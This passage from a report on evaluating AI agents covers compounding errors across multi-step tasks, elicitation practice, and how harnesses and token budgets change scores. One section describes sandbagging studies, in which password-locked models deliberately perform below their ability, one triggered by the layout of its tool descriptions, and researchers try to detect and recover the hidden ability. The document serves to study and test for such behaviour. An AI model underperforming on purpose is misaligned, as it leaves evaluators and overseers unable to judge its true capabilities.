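The gap between partial and full success is much larger in *SaaS-Bench*. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available points, the most of any model tested, but fully completed only four of the 106 tasks (3.8%). Shi and colleagues explain the gap with pⁿ. An agent that passes each checkpoint 95% of the time would pass all twelve checkpoints of a task only 54% of the time. At the much lower rates they measured, they consider near-zero completion mathematically inevitable.

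Taken literally, this argument implies that a 43.9% chance of passing each of ten checkpoints would give a completion rate of about 0.03%, less than a hundredth of the actual rate. Differences between tasks may explain the gap. Tasks with six or fewer checkpoints had an average score of 65%, and 0.65⁶ is about 7.5%, so all four successes could have come from a few short tasks.

Another of Shi and colleagues' cases shows that the checkpoints also aren't independent. An agent had to record a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer, along with its invoices and a payment. It also filled in the contact person's name, and the accounting program created a customer named Elena Vasquez instead. The agent lost one point out of 33 for the wrong customer, and nine more when four later checks failed because they looked for records belonging to the company.

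When one mistake causes several failures, multiplying the pass rates overstates the chance that a run will fail at least one check. Suppose each of five checks fails in 10% of runs. If the failures are independent, 59% of runs pass all five checks, compared with 90% if the failures always occur together. The average partial score is the same in both cases.

### When earlier work makes later steps harder

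Dependence between steps can also push results below the prediction. *ChainSWE* (Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on series of bugs, each series from a single software project. In one condition, each bug starts from a correct version of the code. In another, the agent's earlier changes stay in place, but the conversation restarts for each bug. Across 100 chains with 304 bugs, average success per bug fell from 58.9% in the first condition to 36.5% in the second. Nearly half of the later failures in the second condition (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

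For a chain of three bugs, cubing the first rate gives 20% and cubing the second gives 5%. An evaluator who tested each bug from a clean start would therefore overestimate success on the chain. The contrast with *APIFlow-Bench* probably comes from what the agent carries forward. A model that remembers how an API works can use that knowledge later, whereas an agent that inherits its own faulty code without the conversation that produced it has to deal with the faults but keeps little of what it learned.

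Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why success may fall with length. More steps give ordinary errors more chances to occur, the steps in long tasks may be harder, and earlier work may make later steps harder. They propose measuring how far a chain departs from its prediction as

Γ = ln(P expected / P observed)

An agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, Γ is about 1.41. For GPT-5.5 on the 20-segment chains, using the 35% prediction, Γ is about −0.73. It is negative because the agent did better than predicted. Γ measures the gap but doesn't explain it. To find the cause, the evaluator has to change one thing, such as clearing the conversation or correcting the code, and see whether the gap closes.

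Without such an experiment, readers can easily mistake a symptom of failure for its cause. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long coding tasks in which none of the 71 runs that compacted the conversation succeeded, while 8.9% of the other runs did. Compaction may have removed information the agent needed, or runs that were already going badly may have lasted long enough to trigger it.

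Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, conclude from 27 papers that skill at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success on the whole task. They also report that failures compound non-linearly as chains get longer. This second finding alone would not show that later steps are harder, because if each of n steps succeeds independently with the same probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ, which is already non-linear in n.

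### Similar scores on single challenges, different scores on scenarios

A large difference between two models on long chains may therefore reflect a small difference on each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, contains a possible example. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, which compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, well-defined challenges and on multi-stage attack scenarios.

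| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single challenges: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Single challenges: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The scores in two of the three challenge areas were close, yet the success rate on the scenarios more than doubled. If a scenario had 20 equally difficult steps, a rise from 93.7% to 97.4% per step would produce this result. But Irregular does not report how many steps the scenarios have, and the single challenges are not those steps. The 15-point gain in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is also substantial.

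The evasion score suggests that the challenges are a poor guide to the scenarios. If a scenario had two steps as hard as the evasion challenges, Astra would succeed at most about 27% of the time unless it could recover from failures. Either most scenarios don't contain such steps or Astra often finds a way past them. Irregular designed the scenarios to test planning, adaptation and recovery, so either a better r or a better p could explain the improvement. Running each stage separately from a saved state, with and without a chance to recover, would show which explanation is right. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain, because there are only ten scenarios and no published intervals.

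### Is the sudden jump an effect of the scoring?

Researchers had a similar argument about language models before agents became common. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and seemed to appear abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of score could create the jump. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarizes their argument with a score of the form xⁿ, the same formula as for a chain. A smooth improvement per token looks sudden if an answer counts only when all 32 of its tokens are correct, but looks smooth if the score gives credit for each correct token.

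This doesn't explain every jump. The 2022 paper had already tried scores with partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored multiple-choice tests by the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, rather than by whether its answer was right. Performance still began to improve only after the model's training error had fallen below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also argues that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, remains discontinuous when the metric changes.

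Schaeffer and colleagues' argument explains well when end-to-end success on a chain appears. An evaluator who sees that success jump should check whether success per step, or the share of milestones reached, was already rising. Scores that count only fully completed tasks can hide this progress. On *SaaS-Bench*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both completed 3.8% of the tasks, but Opus earned 43.9% of the points and GPT-5.4 earned 37.0%.

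The argument is much weaker as a reason to dismiss the capability itself. Many chains have all-or-nothing consequences, whatever the scoring rule. A researcher can choose to give partial credit for a nearly correct sentence, but a customer gets no refund if the agent makes three correct calls and then fails to issue it. A new tool can also cause a real jump, because a missing tool sets one factor in the product of step success rates to zero.

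When per-step success improves steadily, end-to-end scores give little warning before a model starts completing long chains. At 90% per step, a model completes a 32-step chain about 3% of the time, so a test of 20 runs has about a 50% chance of recording no successes. The model would then score zero, even though raising its per-step rate by eight percentage points, to 98%, would let it complete the chain about half the time.

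## How do evaluators draw out a chained capability?

An evaluator may be able to raise an agent's success rate per step from 90% to 98% without changing the model. For example, if the agent keeps failing because a tool rejects its date format, correcting the tool description may be enough. Elicitation is largely a search for such fixes. The evaluator states the target outcome, runs a baseline, reads the logs to find where the chain fails, and separates failures a competent user could fix from those that reflect the model. The evaluator then changes one part of the setup, tests it on development tasks, and repeats. When further changes stop helping, the evaluator freezes the setup and runs it once on tasks held out from tuning.

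These steps don't guarantee a good result. The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and finds that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A harness that suited last year's model may therefore not suit this year's.

### The target and the baseline

For the refund agent, the target might be to record a refund in the shop's database for the amount the policy allows, in at most 50 tool calls and without human help. If evaluators set these terms after seeing the results, they can change the target to match whatever the agent achieved. In the AI Security Institute's protocol, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study as part of the experimental design.

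The baseline is the success rate with an ordinary setup before any tuning. If that setup is too bare, every later change will look impressive. In guidelines from March 2024, METR set a minimum setup in which the model can reason in writing, can use a command line and see the output, and has some way to handle tasks that outgrow its context window.

A baseline can also expose faults unrelated to the harness. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences. One possible cause is that hosting companies may offer the same model with different context lengths. A shorter context might not matter on a single question, but it can end a long chain early.

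### Which failures are worth repairing?

METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily more elicitation could remove them. "Spurious" failures are weak evidence about the model's ability and have a simple fix that works on almost any task. For example, the harness may cut off the instructions, or the agent may submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea. "Tradeoff" failures are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may worsen performance on others. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step, but telling it to check less could introduce errors on other tasks.

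METR suggests recognizing spurious behavior by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake recurs in the same direction. If the refund agent always stops to wait for a confirmation that nobody will send, the failure is probably spurious. A line in the prompt is unlikely to help if the agent sometimes refunds too much and sometimes too little.

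When METR made these recommendations, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected. It called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". At least one of the category boundaries has since moved. METR listed difficulty compressing the necessary information from a long task into the context window as an example of a real failure. Harnesses now do much of this compression, so an evaluator in 2026 should first check whether a better harness removes the failure.

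*ReCreate* (2026) suggests how often a failure that looks like a model's limit depends on the harness. With the model held fixed, the best of several harnesses solved 147 tasks, but the harnesses solved 184 between them. The best harness therefore missed 37 tasks that the same model completed with another harness, and the other harnesses missed 65 to 82. Some of these differences may be luck, because running one harness several times would also solve tasks that a single run missed.

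In a chain, an early failure hides later ones. If the refund agent never gets past the order lookup, its logs don't show how it would apply the policy. The evaluator can repair the lookup and read a new set of logs, or start the agent from a saved state in which the lookup has already succeeded. METR recommends repeating the cycle until no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has addressed either every major type of failure or the five most important types, even if new types are still appearing.

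### What the common changes repair

Most changes to a setup address a particular kind of break in the chain, and evaluators can take almost any of them too far. The examples below apply these changes to the refund agent.

| Change | Break it repairs | When it gives away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer tool formats | The model sends "$48.64" to a tool that accepts only "48.64" | The description contains the amount for this order |
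| Better error messages | The tool returns only "failed", so the model can't tell what to correct | The message states the correct refund |
| Planning prompts | The model issues the refund before reading the policy | The prompt lists the four calls in order |
| Memory | The model loses the order number between sessions | The memory contains notes from an earlier successful run |
| Compaction | The record of earlier calls fills the context window | The evaluator writes the condensed record and picks out the facts that matter |
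| Retries | The payment service times out once | The grader tells the agent after each attempt whether the amount was right |
| More tokens | The run stops after the third call | The agent can keep guessing until the refund tool accepts an amount |
| Fine-tuning | The model ignores its tools or refuses the task | The training examples include the test orders |

A planning prompt can change an agent's written plan without changing its actions. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) examined agents that design ways of selecting training data. When the prompt named possible strategies, the share of steps that tried a new family of methods rose from 27% to 43%, but the best result was no higher than the 34.0 points reached with an open prompt. A stricter procedure for adapting methods from research papers did change what the agent carried out, and its best result was 34.9. The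 gain was small, and only 20% of this agent's iterations brought an immediate improvement, a smaller share than with the open prompt. If a new planning prompt works, the tool calls in the log should change along with the plan.

Compaction matters most in long chains, where the record of earlier calls can fill the context window. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000, it fills within 100 calls. The harness can then have the model summarize the record and continue from the summary. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performs better on the company's cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing multi-step attacks, when the harness compacts the record while keeping the relevant context. Testing without compaction would therefore understate what this model can do.

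Compaction also adds a step that can fail. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping a fact that the agent will need at the end, the fact survives five rounds only 77% of the time. METR's guidelines note that a terse summary may omit something important, while a long one soon fills the window again. To find out whether compaction broke a chain, an evaluator can look for a call that needed a fact that was in the record before compaction but not after. If the agent also saves facts outside the context window, such as order numbers in a file, it can recover them when a summary drops them.

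"Retries" can mean different things. Repeating a request that timed out fixes a technical fault. Letting the agent submit several answers and telling it which are wrong changes the task, because the shop's agent wouldn't get that feedback in real use. METR (2024) had difficulty finding published harnesses for its tests because some, such as Reflexion, assume that the agent can submit repeatedly and receive feedback each time, which METR's tasks didn't allow.

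Extra tokens help only if the agent was running out of them. Evaluators can check this by plotting the success rate against tokens used, counting every unfinished run as a failure. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the budget may be too small. A sudden rise just before the limit can mean agents are rushing to submit what they have.

### One change at a time, and a final test

The evaluator changes one thing at a time because otherwise the cause of a gain stays unclear, as it did with Anthropic's correction of CORE-Bench.

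Even when evaluators change one thing at a time, they can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and the evaluator runs it 20 times before a change and 20 times after. The success rate would have to move by about 31 percentage points before the difference clearly exceeded chance. If the evaluator instead tries ten changes that do nothing, with 20 runs each, and keeps the one with the best score, that score will average about 67%, although the true rate is still 50%. Evaluators therefore need held-out tasks, on which the chosen setup's score would fall back to about 50%.

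The International Network says that failing to separate tuning data from final test data is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets with no items in common. Evaluators explore the model's behavior by hand on two to five items, tune the setup on 70–80% of the items, and report results from the remaining 20–30%, which they shouldn't look at during tuning. They should record each change, the reason for it, and its effect, along with the settings they discarded. The AI Security Institute likewise has its researchers report negative results, which saves colleagues from repeating them and lets others judge how hard the evaluators tried.

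The network excludes agentic evaluations from the document's scope but says the practices apply to many of them. The percentages are a rule of thumb and work poorly for chained tasks. For example, Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had ten multi-stage scenarios, so this split would leave only two or three for the final test. If each ran once, a single success or failure would move the score by 33 or 50 percentage points.

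Separate tasks can also be related if they share a simulated world. In *APIFlow-Bench*, two of nine worlds accounted for most of the failures on long chains. An evaluator who tuned a harness on some of a world's tasks and tested it on the rest could be measuring how well the harness fits that world's quirks. Testing on worlds that weren't used for tuning would be a stronger test.

METR's 2024 guidelines allow one exception to the frozen setup. If a spurious failure appears in the final test, the evaluator may fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures must still count as failures. The exception is reasonable for a crashed server, but counting the run as a success is too generous for a chain, because a refund run that crashes at the second call provides no evidence about the third and fourth. The exception also gives evaluators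 discretion over the score, so METR recommends that they explain every failed run and let a third party check the explanations against the logs.

### What METR does now

METR has recently put less emphasis on fitting the setup to each model. METR (2026) reports that most of its time-horizon measurements use two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of action and result. In Triframe, one agent suggests a strategy before each action, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated action. METR has not optimized either harness for a particular model family, though it developed Triframe for use with OpenAI's o1-preview.

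To check whether these harnesses were holding models back, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. It told the agents how many tokens they had left and repeated requests that timed out. It then looked for tasks where the companies' harnesses did much worse than its own and read the logs from those tasks. In some cases, the scoring software had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate barely changed.

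Neither company's harness was significantly better than METR's. This result is more convincing because METR looked for scoring errors only where the companies' harnesses had done badly, so corrections could only raise those harnesses' scores. However, the check covered only two models, both now superseded, and METR thinks a prompt discouraging agents from giving up early might moderately improve performance.

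A common harness can't suit every model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its standard harness for o1 and o1-preview. After changing its testing software, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the oldest would have needed major changes to how the harness handles tool calls.

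### Does elicitation find a capability that is known to be there?

An evaluator who stops elicitation too early can miss much of what a model can do. Starace cites a comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with more effort. But such comparisons don't show how much capability the evaluator still missed at the higher score, because nobody knows the model's true limit.

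Researchers can test an elicitation method by hiding a capability on purpose and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They used the score with the password as the target, then tried to reach it by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations that were often wrong left the model below its true level, however many the researchers used.

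These were mostly tests of single answers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't estimate what a model could gain from tools or an agent harness, so even complete success would leave much of a chained capability untested.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included a task that does require tools. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and another team tried to identify those two without knowing how the models had been trained. One of the two underperformed on a set of 78 security challenges, in which an agent uses a command line and Python to find a hidden piece of text. The password that unlocked its hidden ability was a small difference in the layout of the tool descriptions.

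| Method | Gain on the security challenges |
|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | 8 points |
| Supplying the password | 13 points |
| Fine-tuning on one successful run | 35 points |

The prompt result came from the game, and Taylor and colleagues note that the testers struggled to run enough trials for statistical confidence. The testers ran out of time to fine-tune the model on this task, so the 35 points come from a later analysis by researchers who knew which model was hiding its ability.

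If the password restored everything the model could do, fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability and then added 22 points. The single demonstration may have taught the model something new, or the original model may also have needed better elicitation. The researchers probably also inflated the number by training on the same demonstration many times and keeping the version with the largest gain on the evaluation, which is the error that held-out tasks are supposed to prevent. Fine-tuning also raised scores on some tasks for models that weren't hiding anything, so a large gain doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose.

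The same study includes a clear example of a setup that contains the solution. One task was to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against a program that always responds to the same moves in the same way. After fine-tuning on one winning game, most models scored close to 100%, because they only had to repeat the moves. Their scores are therefore almost no evidence that they could play without a game to copy. Testing them on a held-out game would have revealed this only if the opponent played differently.

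METR's guidelines suggest running the whole evaluation procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock lowers the final score. This is a useful minimum test, but Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that hidden abilities are easy to elicit from such models, so success on them is weak evidence about harder cases.

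### Hints from the evaluator

When a hint names the next step, the evaluator supplies part of the capability being tested. The hint can raise the success rate of that step to nearly 100%. Suppose the refund agent reads the policy unprompted 60% of the time and completes each of the other three steps 90% of the time. It succeeds in 44% of runs. If the prompt tells it to read the policy next, and it always does, it succeeds in 73% of runs, even though the model is no better at working out that it needs the policy.

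Greenblatt and colleagues offer a test for prompts that also works for hints. They say a model has a capability if it demonstrates that capability in response to a "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively supply the capability. For a test of translating single French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not. METR similarly treats a failure as spurious if general advice that could go in the prompt for every task, such as the date or how the tools work, fixes it. If the agent needs a fact or hint specific to one task, METR counts the failure as real.

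Whether a hint is legitimate also depends on who would supply it in practice. A shop could easily write its four refund steps into the agent's instructions, so a test that includes those steps would fairly represent the shop's system. The same test would not show that the model can work out how to process a refund in an unfamiliar shop. To measure how much the hint contributes, the evaluator can run the same tasks with and without it and report both success rates.

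*τ-Elicitation* (2026) made such a comparison with voice agents that have to get details from callers over several turns. The agents either chose their own strategy or followed a protocol the researchers gave them. The protocol raised success on a single attempt by 15 to 37 percentage points, depending on the system, and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. The agents were better at following a good procedure than at choosing one. The protocol also narrowed the gaps between companies' systems, so a test that always supplied it would have hidden much of the difference.

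## How much do the harness and the budget change the result?

Part of the difference between two systems' scores can come from the setup, as the voice agents showed. Researchers measure this effect directly by changing the harness while keeping the model and tasks fixed. Their results seem to disagree. In Starace's GAIA study, changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 28 percentage points. In a study of coding agents, it moved scores by at most 8 points but changed the reported tokens per solved task by a factor of about 40.

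### Three harnesses on the same questions

Starace compared three harnesses on GAIA, whose questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One was ReAct, the simple loop that METR also uses. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one role plans, another carries out the plan with tools, and a third checks the answer and can send it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools, and a fresh prompt then carries it out. Five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in each harness, with extended reasoning switched off. These are the Level 2 success rates, leaving out runs that a software fault ended early:

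| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |

Opus 4.7 scores 28 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct when runs that ended in an error code from Anthropic's service are left out. There were 314 such runs, all in the two planning harnesses. If they count as failures, Opus scores 69.8% with Planner-Actor-Rater and the difference halves to 14 points. Counting them as failures penalizes the harness for an error in the provider's software. But leaving them out may remove harder questions, because the error appeared after the harness had dropped earlier tool calls from the record, which happens in long runs.

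ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The other two, both planning harnesses, share a tool set, so Starace considers them the clean comparison. Opus's scores on those two differ by only about 1 point, so much of its 28-point gain may come from the tools. But Haiku's scores differ by 26 points, and Gemini's by 11 in the opposite direction, which shows that the design of the loop can matter a great deal by itself.

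Starace predicted before collecting data that more capable models would depend less on the harness. On Level 1, this held for Anthropic's models, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The harness may therefore matter less for better models on easy tasks but not on hard ones, although the difference in tools makes this uncertain.

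The leading model also changes with the harness. GPT-5.5 leads with ReAct, Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. Opus loses its lead if the faulty runs count as failures. A company could therefore have advertised any of these three models as ranked first by choosing the harness.

### Similar scores at very different cost

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses. The system prompts were nearly identical, and each run had a 15-minute limit.

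| Harness | Tasks solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tasks solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The harness changed the success rate by 0 to 8 points. With one run per task, the 95% interval for the largest gap is 0 to 18 points, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the lower of the two estimates for Opus on GAIA. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

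The averages also don't show how results differ between tasks. On tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 69% of runs and the other two harnesses in 38%, although each figure comes from only 16 runs.

The factor of 40 is less certain than the paper suggests. Tokens per solved task is the total number of tokens used, including those in failed runs, divided by the number of tasks solved. The reported figures imply that Goose used about 13,500 tokens per attempt with Qwen, or roughly 750 per turn, while OpenCode used about 26,000 per turn. An agent normally sends its instructions and the growing record to the model at every turn, so 750 tokens is suspiciously few. Goose reports only a total, and if this total leaves out some of the repeated input, the true ratio is much smaller. Vats and Golev mention accounting as a possible cause but consider the ratio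 robust. Comparing Goose's total with the provider's bills would show whether any input is missing.

Large differences in cost are still plausible. Vats and Golev cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses. The scores were 52.1% and 57.8%, but one harness used about 65 times as many input tokens as the other. For someone choosing an agent, that difference could matter much more than 6 points of accuracy.

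### Does the same model win in every harness?

A harness that adds 20 points to every model changes all the scores and leaves the ranking alone. Conversely, a harness that adds 3 points to one model and takes 3 from a close rival barely changes the scores but can reverse their order. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied the ranking. They used 29,923 runs from a public leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks, to estimate how well two harnesses would agree on which models are better. With a large number of tasks, their measure reduces to

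agreement = M / (M + F)

Agreement between harnesses is M / (M + F), where M is the variance between models that persists across harnesses and F is the variance from some models suiting some harnesses better than others. Agreement is 0.8 when M is 4 and F is 1, and 0.2 when those values are swapped. A harness that raises every model's score by the same amount changes neither M nor F.

Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing research (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947), but only 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing (0.004 to 0.577). The intervals don't overlap, though they are wide because the data include only three harnesses for CORE-Bench Hard and two for Online-Mind2Web. Ranking models with a single harness is therefore much riskier for web browsing than for reproducing research.

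Hardy and colleagues estimate that expanding Online-Mind2Web from 300 tasks to an infinite number would raise the reliability of its model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tried so few harnesses. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, were far more reliable, from 0.935 to 0.994. The leaderboard can therefore reliably show which system did best while giving almost no indication of which model would do best in a different harness.

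The three studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict one another. Starace's 28 points are the largest change in one model's score between harnesses with different tools. Vats and Golev's 0 to 8 points are differences between three established coding agents with similar prompts. Hardy and colleagues measured whether the models' ranking changes, which can happen with small changes in score and doesn't always happen with large ones.

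It is harder to say whether the harness generally matters more than the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that it often does on long tasks when the models are of similar quality. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software tasks, twice each. The harnesses ranged from one with no compaction, retries or checks to one with all three. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

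That ratio partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose the models and harnesses. They picked three models for their similar scores on a public leaderboard and built three harnesses to differ widely. With three very unequal models and three similar harnesses, the ratio could easily have been below 1. They don't claim that it is universal. They also count six reversals of order in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a half-point difference, which is one run in 200.

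### One model, two scores on the same day

The gap between harnesses was much larger for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting, so each game involves a long chain of actions. The score compares the model's performance with a human baseline and is not simply the share of games finished.

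ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves the model's private reasoning across requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
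|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. The Provider Adapter cost less at every setting, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the gap.

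The 62.7% result can be compared with other models' results in the Standard harness. It also shows how Astra performs when it has to decide for itself what to write down, an ability ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should have. It doesn't show the limit of what Astra can do.

The 99.9% score shows that Astra with OpenAI's context management can learn these games about as well as the benchmark can measure. At maximum effort, this system used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The score can't be used to rank the system against models that ran only in the Standard harness. It also can't support a claim of general intelligence, which ARC Prize explicitly declines to make, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

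People made the invalid comparison anyway. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared figure compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. With both models in the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so the mistake exaggerated an improvement that was real and very large.

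OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued before Astra's release that the official harness understated what the company's models could do. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest parts. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cutoff with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

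OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point in the same direction. Neither source reports how much each setting contributed. In the bottom row of the table, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points with no reasoning effort. If a model at that setting produces no private reasoning, the adapter had none to keep, so better memory of the game itself may explain most of the gain.

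ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers couldn't run code.

### What a token limit does

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks on which it deliberately limits its agents to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes with an 80% success rate.

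AISI estimates a model's time horizon by relating its success rate to the time each task takes an expert. Success normally falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which it reaches 80%. When AISI removed the limit, the model completed nearly every task, including the longest at 12 hours, so its success rate never fell to 80% and AISI could not calculate a time horizon. With the limit in place, enough runs failed for AISI to estimate one.

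Even so, the limit is only just low enough, because it causes few failures on the longest tasks. Six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt within the limit, but completed the sixth every time only when the limit was removed. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time within the limit, so the upper end of its estimate is very uncertain. Lowering the limit again would produce more failures, but using longer tasks would be better, and AISI is developing harder tests.

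AISI says that its token limit and simple harness understate what models can do, but they let it compare models over time. Its example of a properly worded result includes the budget: with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

A fixed token limit probably understates some models' ability more than others'. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so the limit may hide more of their ability and make progress look slower than it is. Before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. With a generous token budget and tasks long enough to measure the result, AISI might have found a shorter doubling time.

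The same token limit also affects some harnesses more than others. By the harnesses' own token counts, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per attempt as Goose, so a limit of 100,000 tokens would stop many OpenCode runs but few Goose runs. AISI avoids this problem by using the same simple harness throughout.

A result measured under a token cap is the wrong one for judging danger, because a determined attacker can buy more tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of a success. If a run costs $50 and succeeds 10% of the time, an attacker who can recognize success and try again will spend about $500 on average. The attacker may easily be able to afford that, even though a 10% success rate sounds low.

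### A shared harness or the best one for each system?

Evaluators who favor a shared harness want differences in scores to come from the models. The main example is METR's time-horizon work, which uses two general harnesses. OpenAI notes that METR also keeps the tasks, scoring and curve-fitting the same within each batch of estimates. Tuning harnesses separately for different models can easily undermine the comparison. Starace notes that for its original time-horizon paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the others. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from the extra tuning.

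A shared harness still favors some models over others, as the three different winners on GAIA show. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a test that uses one harness gives a clean ranking only for that harness.

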